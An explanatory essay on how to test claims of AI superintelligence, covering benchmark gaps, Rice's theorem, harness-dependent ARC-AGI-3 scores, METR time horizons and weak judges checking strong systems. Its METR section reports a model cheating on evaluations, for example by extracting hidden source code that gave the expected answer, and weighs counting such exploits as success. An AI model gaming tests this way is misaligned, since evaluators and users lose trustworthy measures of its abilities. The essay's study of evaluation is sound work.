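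The results of both methods hold for only one reference machine. If describing each tested environment took one more bit on another machine, the tested weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. A's lead on those environments would fall to 0.16, while B could gain as much as 0.6 on the untested ones, enough to overtake A. Bennett would call such a result subjective, but anyone can check a claim if the machine is specified.

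The same worst-case reasoning helps with ordinary benchmarks that have missing results. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable.

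Even full marks on the nine missing tasks would not erase Astra's 5.5-point lead if Fable averaged more than about 25% on its other 113. If Fable averaged 40%, for example, full marks on the nine would raise its average to 44.4%, still below the 45.5% Astra would then have. If it averaged 20%, they would raise it to 25.9%, just above Astra's 25.5%. The two models also ran at different effort settings, Fable at its maximum and Astra at "xhigh", and this calculation can't correct for that difference.

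### Why Rice's theorem doesn't rule out testing

Assessing one agent is much easier than writing a program that could assess any agent. Suppose a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it. By Rice's theorem (1953), no program can correctly decide, for all programs, which ones have that property.

If superintelligence is a property of this kind, no program can always detect it. Suppose one could. Given a superintelligent program S and any other program P, we could write a third program that first runs P and then, if P stops, answers every question as S would. If P stops, the third program is superintelligent. If P runs forever, the third program never answers anything, so it isn't. We could therefore use the detector to find out whether P stops, which no general method can do.

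In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent or whether it will harm people. Fox thinks they misapplied the theorem. He calls a trait "semantic" if it depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, and "syntactic" if it also depends on how the program works. The theorem applies only to semantic traits. Speed is syntactic, because adding pointless loops slows a program down without changing its answers.

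Fox suspects that intelligence is syntactic because it requires reasonable speed. He argues that if ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, this would surely affect how intelligent we thought it was. He is more confident that superintelligence requires speed, since it includes beating people at activities such as bullet chess, in which each player has less than three minutes for the whole game. If he is right, the proof about P and S fails, because P might run for a billion years before stopping, and a program that took that long to begin answering wouldn't count as superintelligent.

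Fox presents the time limit as a conjecture and doesn't claim that it makes intelligence decidable. Some syntactic traits are undecidable too. For example, no program can decide for all programs whether they have an even number of lines and stop on every input. Adding a blank line to a program with an odd number of lines makes the number even without changing what the program does, so a program that could decide this trait could also decide which programs always stop. Fox's argument also depends on the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's score ignores how long an agent takes to choose, so "scores higher than an agent that acts at random" is a semantic trait, and Rice's theorem does apply to it.

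Fox points out that the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program, so we may still be able to assess a particular system. For example, no program can determine for every program whether it stops, but we can easily prove that the four-state adding machine stops on any two numbers.

Refuting a claim can be easier than finding a general method for deciding whether such claims are true. No general method can settle whether a program will ever print the number 7, but a single printed 7 refutes the claim that it never will. If a claim covers only a finite list of questions, each with a deadline, examiners can always settle it by asking the questions and timing the answers. The remaining difficulties are practical, such as how to set up the test and what to count as a correct answer.

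### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for the same model, tested with two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test).

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
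|---|---|---|
| What carries over between requests | Notes the model chooses to keep | The model's hidden reasoning, with long conversations compressed |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Effort setting for that score | Maximum | High |
| Score at maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Score at low effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Cost of the best run | $26,098 | $18,817 |

A prediction that Astra would score at least 90% would have been right with one harness and wrong with the other. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same simple interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Both approaches are reasonable, but a comparison between models has to use the same harness throughout.

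Many news reports failed to do this. They compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that ARC Prize had tested with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

The results also refuted ARC Prize's expectation, before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, that AI systems able to solve its games would still need more actions than people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize could recognise its mistake because it had already defined how to count actions and had tested about 500 members of the public.

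The baseline for this result is the median number of actions among the people who completed each level, so beating it doesn't mean beating the best player. ARC Prize also says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A poor score would be evidence against a claim that a system met this definition, but a perfect score would leave all the other skills untested.

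### One model with three time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model needs.

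In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts. The last column of the table shows what each treatment would mean for a hypothetical claim that Sol's horizon is at least 100 hours.

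| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | "At least 100 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Rejected |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Undecided |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported | Supported |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on Sol's other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

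Cheating can reasonably be counted as either failure or success. An employer who wants working software gains nothing from a program that copies the expected answer. But in Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment determines what earns reward, so an agent that earns it in an unexpected way has succeeded. Anyone who claims that a model has a certain horizon should therefore decide how to count cheating before seeing the results.

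METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

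OpenAI's measurements of its own research work give a much lower figure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the estimate was 35%. Success also varied with the type of work:

| Type of research task | Success rate of agents working alone |
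|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The two sets of figures cover different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatically marked tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and so overstate what AI can do in practice. The difference between the figures fits his explanation, though OpenAI's estimates may also involve different models and a different standard of success. The claim that "AI can do a week of human work" is too vague to test unless it specifies which work.

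### When a weaker judge can check a stronger system

An examiner can often check an answer that she couldn't have produced. Suppose someone claims that a system will settle five of twenty listed mathematical conjectures within a month. She can test the claim by running the system's formal proofs through a proof-checking program, even if no mathematician can follow them.

The checker guarantees only the formal statement, and people still have to make sure it means what they intended. Suppose they want a program that sorts lists of numbers and ask for a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. They should also have asked for a proof that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

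In other tasks, a weaker judge can recognise the result. A beginner can tell who won a chess game between two masters without understanding their moves. When there are too many answers to check, an examiner can sample them. If 1% of a million calculations are wrong, a random sample of 300 will include at least one mistake about 95% of the time. If only one calculation is wrong, a sample of that size has a 0.03% chance of including it, so sampling is a poor safeguard when one mistake could be disastrous.

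Another method is to have two strong systems argue before a weaker judge. Suppose they disagree about the total of a million figures, and the judge has time to look up only one. Each system gives a total for each half of the list. Since their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. They then split that half in the same way, and after at most 20 rounds they disagree about a single figure, which the judge looks up. This works if one of the systems is truthful and the dispute can be reduced to something the judge can check.

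Many disputes can't be reduced in this way. Two economists who disagree about a thirty-year plan may agree on every available figure and still weigh the risks differently. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

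These results are evidence that the models fell short, because METR's staff know what makes an evaluation useful to them. The same method would be much less reliable for a system with better judgement than its judges. If people's ratings of philosophical arguments are the answer key, a system that rates the arguments more accurately than the raters will lose marks whenever it disagrees with them. Examiners couldn't tell from a low score whether the system's judgement was superior or poor.

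Examiners can judge some of these abilities by their results. They could ask a system to choose twenty research projects and a group of scientists to choose another twenty, fund all forty, and compare the discoveries after five years. The examiners wouldn't need to understand in advance why a choice was good. But the experiment would be expensive, and the developers would probably have replaced the system long before it ended.

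Success in subjects where answers can be checked quickly is also a poor guide to performance in other subjects. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and works best when a computer can check them. According to Newsroom America, this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction. The subjects that are easiest to test are therefore often those where training works best. A claim that a system surpasses people in virtually all domains also needs evidence from other subjects, even if it takes longer to collect.

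### How to write a refutable claim

Someone who believes that a system is superintelligent can turn the belief into a testable claim as follows:

1. Identify the system exactly. Give the version, effort setting, harness and tools, along with the time and money it may use on each task.
2. List the domains and say how many the system must win. If the claim is about universal intelligence instead, name the reference machine and explain how to choose the environments.
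3. Choose the people for comparison. The median volunteer, the best of ten specialists and a large organisation set very different standards. Give them equivalent equipment.
4. Define success. Say who or what will mark the answers, and whether exploiting a fault in the test counts.
5. Fix the number of tasks, the winning margin and the treatment of missing results.
6. Set a date, and publish the claim before the test along with the result that would refute it.

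Applying the procedure to Bostrom's definition might produce this claim: "By the end of 2027, version X will complete at least ten more tasks than the best of ten specialists in each of at least 18 of these 20 domains. In each domain, version X and the specialists will attempt the same 50 unpublished tasks, with an hour for each." The 18 domains stand for "virtually all", and the ten extra tasks stand for "greatly exceeds". Other people might reasonably choose different numbers, but they would know which ones they disagreed with.

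If version X misses the margin in three domains, the claim is false. Its supporters can write a new claim with a different harness or different domains, but they should test it on new tasks. Otherwise, they could keep adjusting the conditions until the claim fits the old results. The failure wouldn't show that a later version will fail or that superintelligence is impossible.
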